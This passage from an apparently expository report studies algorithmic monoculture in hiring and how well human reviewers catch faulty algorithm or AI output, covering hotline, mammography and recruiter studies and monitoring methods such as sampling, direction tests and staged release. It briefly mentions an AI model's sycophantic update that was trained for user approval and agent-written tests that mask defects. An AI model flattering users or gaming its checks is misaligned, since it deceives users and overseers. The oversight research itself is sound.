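Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Twenty language models scored 60 real CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

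The results changed when the researchers limited the number of jobs, giving 30 firms one job each and letting 60 applicants choose among their offers. Thirty people were sure to go without work, however the firms ranked them. When all the firms used one model, the same people received many offers and could take the job they liked best, so successful applicants were happier with their jobs than when firms used different models. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Someone who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who made one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

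The firms got the best results when each used one of the latest models. These models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but they were also more accurate, and accuracy mattered more in this simulation.

### The reply that the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan base their defence of monoculture on this second kind of market. If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even if the firms share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. Bommasani and colleagues had already acknowledged that some applicants must be rejected everywhere when there are more applicants than jobs.

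Each person's chances can also stay the same when firms share an algorithm. In a small example, candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and we know nothing about how the firms' algorithms will rank them. A shared algorithm can produce six rankings. C is last in two of them, so the probability that C gets no job is one third. Separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job if the first firm ranks someone else first, which happens in four of its six rankings, and the second firm ranks C below the other remaining candidate, which happens in three of its six. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, so the probability is again one third.

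An example from Toups and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Three companies consider ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if each rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least one offer. Hedden and Raghavan reply that such examples assume more jobs when the algorithms differ. If the three companies have only eight jobs between them, two of the ten will be unemployed either way.

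The dispute is partly about what counts as an opportunity. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues in a later manuscript that an applicant has had a chance only if a person considers the application. On that view, more people get a chance when employers use different screening programs, even if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan disagree, pointing out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still started the season with a chance of winning the championship. They accept that an interview can give an unsuccessful applicant practice or confidence, but think this is usually worth little without the job.

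Hedden and Raghavan argue that using separate algorithms does not necessarily protect disadvantaged groups. Ninety algorithms are less likely to all have the same prejudice than one is to have it, but people can miss out without coming last on anyone's list. If every firm ranks you second, and each has a different favourite, you can still end up with no job. Which arrangement is riskier for a group depends on what we assume about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude that group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still might by chance.

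Much of the reply therefore depends on not knowing how applicants will be ranked. The probability of one third holds when all rankings are equally likely, so it doesn't reflect which candidates deserve the jobs. In the example of the three applicants worth 10, 2 and 0, one person goes without a job under either arrangement, but the best applicant is left out 12% of the time with the shared algorithm and 4% with separate staff. We also sometimes know more than the argument assumes. Once an employer learns that a shared algorithm reads a scale backwards, strong applicants no longer have the same chance as everyone else.

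A shared algorithm might also leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this is possible but not inevitable, since any reasonable algorithm will consider new qualifications and experience. They add that separate algorithms can also keep someone out of work. Suppose two firms hire one person each. If one ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B goes without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B goes without again.

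### What separate algorithms add

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms together provide more information about applicants than one algorithm of the same quality. They argue that firms can keep this advantage by combining the algorithms into a single ensemble that averages their scores. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The firms hired the best people when they all used the ensemble. They did almost as well with separate algorithms, and worse than either with one ordinary shared algorithm.

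Averaging 25 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among language models, it falls only to about 0.24. Hedden and Raghavan themselves call the assumption of independence implausible, and correlation weakens the case for both separate algorithms and the ensemble. An ensemble may also be too expensive to build, because someone would have to collect all the information that each firm now gathers for itself. It would not protect against a reversal of the final combined score, which would reach every firm at once.

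Hedden and Raghavan find one objection most persuasive, that a shared system may stop looking for good candidates too soon. Suppose a platform shows recruiters a good new candidate, and the first few happen to scroll past. If the platform concludes that the candidate is weak and stops showing the profile, nobody will discover the mistake. With several separate platforms, one of them may happen to show the candidate to recruiters who are interested. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a choice between two options of unknown quality, where each user picks whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, users who share all their information are more likely to settle on the worse option than users split into separate groups.

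They think real markets reduce the danger. Large platforms deliberately show some less promising results to learn about them, and in hiring, most firms cannot get their first choice and have to try someone else. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, although the ensemble did at least as well as both.

### Debts, benefits and diagnoses

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending and college admissions, because lenders have limited money and colleges have limited places. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The reply applies less well to lending than to college admissions, since lenders can decide to lend less. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote an account of lenders whose similar ways of assessing credit all failed when the economy changed.

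The reply does apply to some of the failures described earlier. The health score, which predicted spending, automatically selected a fixed 3% of patients for extra care, so its fault changed which patients were chosen but not how many. If every hospital in a region used that score, the number of places would stay the same, but a patient it underrated could not get a better assessment by changing hospitals.

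Robodebt had no such limit. When the government raised a false debt by averaging one person's income, nobody else's debt went away. A missed cancer does not lead to a correct diagnosis for another patient either. In these settings the number of people harmed can change, and whether separate systems help depends on how many wrong decisions it takes to harm someone.

Suppose 10,000 people each receive three decisions, and each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong.

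| | One shared system that always repeats its error | Three independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with three wrong decisions | 1,000 | 10 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | 1,000 | 2,710 |

A patient with cancer who sees three doctors may need only one correct diagnosis to start treatment. If the doctors used independent systems, all three would miss the cancer in only 10 of 10,000 such patients, compared with 1,000 if they shared one system. Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion is strongest in cases like this, where one success is enough and doesn't take a place from someone else.

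The opposite is true of false debts, because a single wrong demand can do serious harm. If three agencies could each send one, independent systems would send at least one false demand to 2,710 people, while a shared system would send three to each of 1,000 people. It isn't obvious which is worse, because independent systems would leave more people fighting a false debt, but someone with three at once may be much less able to cope. False alarms in medicine raise the same problem if any one of them leads to an unnecessary operation.

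People who claim benefits rarely have several agencies to choose from. They have to get a second opinion through an appeal, which helps only if the person hearing it does not rely on the same calculation.

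## Experiments on people who check algorithms

A second opinion helps only if the person giving it can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Researchers can test this by deliberately showing people wrong output, but that would be unethical when a child's safety depends on the decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff at a child-welfare hotline wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the county's records to study how the staff responded to those scores.

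### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its workers a tool that condenses hundreds of items from government records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home, and the other estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. If the removal model gives any child 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

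The fault was in the models' input data. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later reran the models on corrected data to find the score each worker should have seen. Most displayed scores were the same as the corrected ones or very close, but a few were more than 12 points too low. The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, since workers had no choice to make in those cases, which left 11,802 referrals.

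Workers did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after August 2016, probably because it didn't have the staff for more, but it chose different calls to investigate. Among families whose corrected removal score was 18 or more, the share it investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

To find out whether workers also followed wrong scores, the researchers compared calls with similar displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of those whose score was right or too high. The shares would have been the same if workers had simply obeyed the tool. Families who belonged in the mandatory group had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

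Workers were worse at sparing families whose scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Lower down the scale, overestimated scores made much less difference to the pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study with the opposite result, in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

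A corrected score is still a prediction, so the researchers also looked at what happened after an investigation, when a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked out families with real problems. The comparison leaves out the families they turned away, because nobody visited them.

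### Correcting a case without finding the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could identify many of the underestimated cases. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that workers never suspected the score was wrong. Workers could hear the caller and read the family's records, which were still correct. Someone who gave some weight to this information and some to the score would investigate families whose scores were too low more often, without noticing an error.

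Suppose a worker estimates each family's score from 1 to 20, then averages her estimate with the score the tool displays. The tool displays 12 for two families. The first family's score is correct, and she also estimates 12, so her average is 12. The second family's score should be 18, and she estimates 18 from the file, so her average is 15. She is more likely to investigate the second family, even though she believes the tool is working.

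Averaging would not protect anyone from a reversed scale. If the tool showed 21 minus the correct score S, and the worker gave the screen a weight of w, her combined estimate would be

(1 − w)S + w(21 − S) = 21w + (1 − 2w)S

If she gave the score on the screen a weight of one quarter, she would still rank families in the right order, but the differences between them would be half as large. With equal weights, every family would get 10.5, and her own knowledge would have no effect. With any greater weight on the screen, she would rank the safest families as the most dangerous. To do well under a reversal, she would have to realise that the scores were wrong and stop using them. The Allegheny workers might have done so, since a reversal is much easier to notice than a few missing records, but how they responded to mild errors cannot show whether they would have.

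The researchers do not credit the workers with finding the fault itself. They think workers might have found it if the tool had shown the data behind each score, but they add that a neat summary might instead have discouraged people from opening the original records.

### Radiologists and an imaginary AI

Automation bias, or too much trust in a system's output, can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The hotline workers avoided many omission errors and fewer commission errors, while radiologists in a 2023 experiment did much worse.

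Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists categorized correctly.

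| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. On the 12 mammograms with misleading suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a breast looked. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions could not have known who would reject the wrong ones.

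These percentages don't predict what would happen in a working hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the comparison within each reader as a strength but notes that the study measured responses to a simulated system. Thirty per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and readers had first seen ten correct ones, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right without one.

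A smaller experiment does include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. Some marks falsely indicated an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the false marks, but only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The numbers are small, but they support the mammography result that experience helps, and the false marks seem not to have affected the most experienced readers at all.

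An AI that misses a problem may do more harm than one that raises a false alarm. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these images less, so they had less evidence with which to contradict the AI. An Allegheny worker, by contrast, had to listen to the call whatever the score was.

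### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who, unlike the hotline staff and the radiologists, had been warned about errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, along with interviews to help explain the results.

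To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and then decided how much of a profitable loan to pay back. The team trained models on the results to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with other facts, while the "fair" models left both out. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

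Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. A group of 460 had no AI, 474 people had the fair version and 477 had the generic version. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, the researchers told the group with the generic version that the tool took account of gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had counted.

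Even so, people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices to the same extent with and without AI, so the fair AI did not stop them acting on their prejudices.

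People often went against the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the 477 people with the generic AI made 5,724 choices, and a small influence in the same direction on each choice was enough to change who got hired. Someone who rejects a biased system's advice nearly half the time may feel independent and still pass on its bias.

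The generic AI was also wrong in a different sense, because it was unfair but not inaccurate. Most participants would have earned more by always following either version, so they stood to gain from discriminatory advice, though only by a few euros. In follow-up interviews, which covered 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody had told them when to override the AI or whether their decisions had turned out well. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion. People in that experiment chose three of five candidates to interview after seeing biased suggestions, which were also simulated.

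### Forty-one policies and 106 experiments

Many laws rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but it does not work if the radiologists and recruiters are typical. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight roles these policies give them.

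A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve each result. People with real discretion often use it badly too. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while judges in several American states frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and more often when the defendant was Black. According to Green, the usual ways of making oversight meaningful have disappointing results. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

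Green also gives a reason to expect this. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than their previous job. He thinks policies that require oversight may even do damage, because they make a poor algorithm seem safe and leave a junior official to take the blame.

Green mentions the Allegheny result in half a sentence, as an exception, and contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. He describes how he found and sorted the policies, but he discusses a selection of experiments and does not count the results on each side. His conclusion also depends on what a policy is for, because people who cannot improve a good algorithm's predictions may still be able to stop a very bad one.

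In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) systematically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

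People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as benefit officers and radiologists do.

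Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same method for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

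A simple sum shows what the people contributed:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + wrong answers repaired − right answers spoiled

With the birds, the gain of 17 percentage points means people corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, although designers have put much effort into both.

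The experiments varied greatly, and researchers chose tasks they could run in a study, so the averages may not apply to a particular office. The systems tested are also older than the strongest current ones. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, there may also be more tasks where adding a human reviewer makes results worse on average.

### Reviewers as insurance

Experimenters mostly test algorithms that are working normally, so an average of this kind does not show whether an office should keep its reviewers. Reviewers might, for example, catch 60% of wrong decisions but also overturn 2% of right ones. If the algorithm is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, they would correct 60 errors and introduce 198, so the office would make 138 fewer errors without them. If a fault makes half of all decisions wrong, the same reviewers would correct 3,000 errors and introduce 100.

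With these invented rates, the reviewers reduce the expected number of errors only if the probability of such a fault is above about 4.5%. If they catch only 20% of wrong decisions, close to the inexperienced radiologists' rate, that threshold rises to about 16.5%. Reviewers who perform poorly on average can therefore still be useful against a rare and serious fault, but only if they keep disagreeing with the algorithm when its output is plausible.

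### Checking the work of language models

Language models are best at producing plausible output, and newer experiments test whether people check it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. In a preliminary study with 12 people, users accepted plausible work without examining it properly and realised this only afterwards.

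Some participants made only generic checks. Others looked for problems in a way that could not have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In the example of the reversed scholarship list, a generic check would be to run the selection program and see that it returns two names and no error message, which shows only that the program runs. To check that it selects the right people, the programmer must enter an applicant whose result is already known.

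Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they had difficulty reviewing code written by agents, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test can only catch mistakes its writer thought of, and if the agent also wrote the test, the code and the test may contain the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar studied how developers work rather than how often they miss errors. The developers did much of their supervision before there was any output to review, by setting limits for the agent and planning the task with it.

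A fuller record of what an agent did can give reviewers more to overlook. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long display of the agent's steps, with summaries between them, missed small errors that had a large effect. Designs that focused on the steps gave people useful context, but that context could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

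Participants in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) knew they were looking for mistakes and still missed some in chatbots' answers. The paper's explanation is that people's confidence depends mainly on how an answer is written, including its language, density and style. None of these studies followed people reviewing decisions about benefits or medical care, and the one with 36 participants is too small to give a reliable rate for programmers in general.

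### Why the results differ

The hotline workers' success and the radiologists' failure partly reflect differences in how their decisions were scored. The hotline workers decided only whether to investigate, so a modest adjustment could be enough to produce the right decision. The radiologists had to name the exact category, so one who moved two categories away from a wrong suggestion but stopped one short of the correct answer was still marked wrong. The reviewers' tasks and information also differed between the studies.

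| | Hotline | Mammograms | Hiring and lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | some scores, because of missing data | 12 of 40 suggestions in the main set | use of gender and nationality |
| What else the reviewer could see | the call and the family's full records | the mammogram | the same facts that the AI used |
| Whether reviewers had a warning | no general warning reported | no, they believed in the AI | yes |
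| Freedom to disagree | yes, with approval for the highest scores | yes | yes |

The most convincing explanation for the Allegheny result is that workers had independent information about the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this a key factor, because workers could still see the history that the tool had lost. The recruiters had no information that the AI lacked. But none of the three studies gave extra information to some reviewers and withheld it from others, so this explanation remains a conjecture. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because radiologists had independent evidence in the mammogram and still followed the suggestion.

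Time may also matter, because people need it to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect them contributed to the result at the hotline, and cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. They did not test this at the hotline, and neither the mammography experiment nor the Joint Research Centre's varied how much time people had.

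The evidence for an effect of experience is stronger, since both radiology experiments compared readers at three levels of experience. But researchers cannot assign experience, so experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the score already on the screen would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data because everyone at the hotline had learned to judge calls before the tool was introduced.

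The effect of rare errors is even less certain, because none of the three main studies compared different error rates. A radiologist who sees 12 bad suggestions in 40 has many chances to become suspicious, so people might do worse when only one suggestion in a thousand is wrong. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. A common fault could therefore be easier to resist than a rare one, provided people recognise the first few errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal when their list contains more cancers than usual.

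Reviewers were free to disagree in all three cases, so that freedom cannot explain the contrast. They still need it to correct any error, and assessors in Australian aged care lack it because they may not override their tool. The Allegheny staff used it even when they had to ask a supervisor, and did not investigate a third of the calls that had a mandatory label.

The consequences reviewers face for mistakes may matter more than formal permission. A call worker who ignores a real danger may be held responsible, while the recruiters in the experiment risked only a few euros. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making people feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability, along with the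 task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect the size of the bias. Nobody varied accountability in Allegheny or in the mammography experiment.

Researchers could separate several of these explanations. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial that randomly chose which households' scores staff would see. The trial measures the effect of having a score. Deliberately giving staff wrong scores would put children at risk, but a laboratory version could use old calls with known outcomes, reverse the scores for some workers, and let only half of them open the family's records.

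## Which forms of supervision can catch a repeated error

Supervisors have many chances to find an error that repeats, and they need to recognise it only once before they can look for its cause. This helps more when the fault affects many cases and when the person or program checking them can tell a wrong decision from a right one.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a fault makes a share f of all decisions wrong, and a reviewer who sees one of these decisions recognises the error with probability d. A single randomly chosen check then finds the fault with probability fd. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them find it at least once is

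1 − (1 − fd)^n

The table applies this to a fault that affects 1% of decisions.

| Chance of recognising a wrong decision (d) | Chance that 300 checks find the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 78% | about 600 |
| 0.2 | 45% | about 1,500 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The number of checks needed to find a repeated error does not depend on how many decisions the system makes. Three hundred checks work as well for ten million decisions as for ten thousand, so an office doesn't have to hire reviewers in proportion to its workload.

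The formula can also give the number of people a fault harms before anyone finds it. If reviewers check a share s of decisions as the office makes them, they recognise each wrong decision with probability sd. On average, the first one they recognise is wrong decision number 1/(sd). If they check 1% of decisions and d is 0.2, that is the 500th. This number doesn't depend on the share of cases affected, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but also harms people more slowly.

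All this assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that d is 0.2 because there is a 20% chance that the office has taught its reviewers to read a scale correctly, and otherwise none of them can see the error. Then 300 checks find the fault only 19% of the time, and no number of checks can raise this above 20%. Similarly, the two agencies behind Australia's automatic benefit cancellations had little chance of catching their fault because both believed that the cancellations were lawful.

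An office is more likely to find a repeated error if it concentrates its checks on the group where it suspects one. If the same fault affects 20% of a small group of applicants, 14 checks within that group are enough for a 95% chance of finding it, provided reviewers recognise every error. But someone has to suspect that group first, so the office still needs to check a random sample of cases for faults nobody has thought of.

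Reviewers also object to some correct decisions. If they do so 2% of the time, a sample of 300 will produce about six mistaken objections. With d at 0.2, it will produce on average fewer than one justified objection to the fault. A supervisor who judges each objection separately could easily dismiss the justified one, so it helps to look for something the disputed cases have in common.

### What a check is worth

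Juan Mateos-Garcia of the innovation foundation Nesta worked out when review justifies its cost, in the economic model that Robohub published in 2017. Let a be the probability that the algorithm decides correctly, r the reward for a correct decision, p the penalty for a wrong one and k the share of decisions that people check. Without review, a decision is worth ar − (1 − a)p on average. A reviewer who corrects an error both gains the reward and avoids the penalty, and has the chance to do this in a share (1 − a)k of decisions. Review therefore pays when

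(r + p)(1 − a)k > cost of review per decision

Suppose the algorithm is right 99% of the time, a correct decision earns $10 and an error costs $200. Reviewing every case is then worth up to $2.10 per decision. If a check takes five minutes and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, each check costs $2.50, so the office would lose money.

Mateos-Garcia acknowledges that his model assumes supervisors are perfectly accurate. If they recognise only a fifth of the errors, review is worth at most $0.42 per decision. The model also assumes that the results of decisions are independent, and that a reviewer who finds an error corrects only that decision. Dropping the independence assumption can make review more valuable, because if all the errors have the same cause, finding one can prevent every later error.

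Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a month and a single fault causes all of its errors, which cost $21,000 a month. Checking every decision would cost $25,000, but checking a random sample of 300 would cost $750. Even if finding the fault saves only one month's losses, the sample is worthwhile when the probability of such a fault is above about 4%. If reviewers recognise a fifth of the errors, this threshold rises to about 8%.

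The model also supports keeping reviewers when an algorithm is working well, because a fault could suddenly cut its accuracy. If accuracy fell to 50%, checking a decision would be worth up to $105. Mateos-Garcia recommends keeping people involved as a buffer against such declines, particularly where penalties are delayed, hidden or fall on people outside the organisation. An organisation that leaves other people's losses out of p will check too little. Income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme cost the government nothing at first, because the losses fell on the people who received false debts.

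### Tests of direction

To judge a single score, a reviewer needs to know roughly what it should be, but to test the direction of scoring, a tester only needs to know whether a given change should raise or lower the score. The tester changes one input in a case and runs the system again to see whether the score moves the right way. In the scholarship example, raising an applicant's exam marks should never lower her chance of a place. A completely reversed system fails the first such test, so testers do not need a large sample to catch it.

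The test must cover the whole process, from the input to the final decision. If one department's correct scores go into another's software, and that software treats high scores as low ones, a test that checks only the scores will miss the fault.

The table suggests how direction tests might have worked on some of the faults described earlier.

| Fault | Possible test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
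| OpenAI's reversed reward | compare the final reward for a cheerful passage and an explicit one before training | exposes the fault |
| Duke's swapped drug labels | enter a cell line known to resist the drug | exposes the fault |
| Pneumonia model | add asthma to a patient's record | exposes the fault, if someone thinks of asthma |
| Robodebt's averaging | move a person's wages from the months on benefit to the months before | exposes the fault, because the calculated entitlement does not change |
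| Health score that predicted spending | add a chronic illness | misses the fault, because the score rises as expected |

The health score passes a direction test because a wrong proxy usually moves in roughly the right direction. The test can show that illness raises the score, but not that the score rises too little for Black patients.

In research, the right direction may be what people are trying to find out. The team that tested the support programme for lung patients could not have assumed that it reduced hospital visits, but they could have run their analysis on invented data in which it halved visits. If the analysis showed that visits had doubled, the group codes were reversed.

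These tests are easy to devise once the fault is known. They show that direction tests can expose serious errors, but they do not show how many unknown errors an office would find by running them.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit the damage by giving a new system only a small share of cases and comparing their outcomes with the rest. If a fault affects one decision in ten, a first stage of 100 cases harms about 10 people, while a full release to 10,000 harms about 1,000.

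The first stage has to include enough people to distinguish a fault from chance. Suppose 2% of people normally complain, and a fault raises this to 3%. Among 100 people, the fault would raise the expected number of complaints from two to three, but a working system would produce three or more about a third of the time. Among 1,000 people, the expected number would rise from 20 to 30, and a working system would produce 30 or more only about 2% of the time. Even then, a developer who treats 30 or more complaints as the sign of a fault would miss it almost half the time. The developer also has to give people time to complain before starting the next stage.

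In two cases, a small trial gave little protection against the problems that followed. HMRC piloted its Child Benefit checks, then moved the employment check to the end of the process before expanding the scheme, so the pilot could not reveal the effects of that change. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but it had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

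### Watching totals and appeals

Monitoring totals can reveal a fault that no single case would, as when Facebook's engineers noticed a surge in misinformation. This works only if the fault changes something the organisation counts.

Successful appeals are often better evidence than complaint counts, because somebody has examined the case. To detect a repeated fault, an office has to record why each appeal succeeded and compare the reasons. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people and 50 of them appeal successfully for the same reason. Those 50 errors would be hard to explain as separate mistakes. But if a different tribunal or caseworker settles each appeal and nobody compares them, the office learns nothing about the other 950 people.

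An office could decide in advance that three successful appeals on the same grounds will trigger a search for similar cases. It would still miss errors that nobody has a reason to report. In the reversed scholarship list, the two weak applicants who received places would not complain. Patients whose doctors never considered them for extra care would probably not know that a score had counted against them.

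Online companies collect reports from users in a similar way. According to Robohub, this keeps supervision cheap and covers many decisions, but users have to see violent or upsetting material before they can report it. In 2017, Facebook announced it was hiring 3,000 people to moderate its content, almost a fifth of its workforce at the time.

### A cord that anyone can pull

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a problem. This lights a signal called an *andon* (Japanese for lantern) and calls a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot solve the problem in time. Sakichi Toyoda used the same idea before his son founded the car business, when he built looms that stopped by themselves if a thread broke.

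After OpenAI's 2019 training run went wrong while the researchers slept, Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories. A similar mechanism could also help in a benefits office, where a junior official may see many similar false debts but have no authority over the program that creates them.

The drawback is that false alarms become more frequent as more people are able to raise them. If each worker stops the system by mistake once in 1,000 days, a team of 50 will have a false stop on about 5% of days, and a team of 1,000 on about 63%. If a real fault also occurs once in 1,000 days, the team of 50 will have about 49 days with a false stop for every real fault. Managers may then start to ignore the signal or discourage people from using it.

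Requiring two separate pulls on the same day would reduce the 50-person team's false stops to about one day in 840. This would hardly delay the response to a fault that everyone can see, such as a model that writes nothing but explicit text, but it would work less well for a fault that only one worker knows enough to recognise. Toyota's arrangement is a different compromise, in which the first pull brings someone to look but does not immediately stop the line.

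The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it stops. Engineers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy. If a benefits agency stops its whole system, people may go without money for food. A safe stop would halt new penalties while payments continue, as when Australia's employment department stopped automatic cancellations in July 2024.

### Independently written programs

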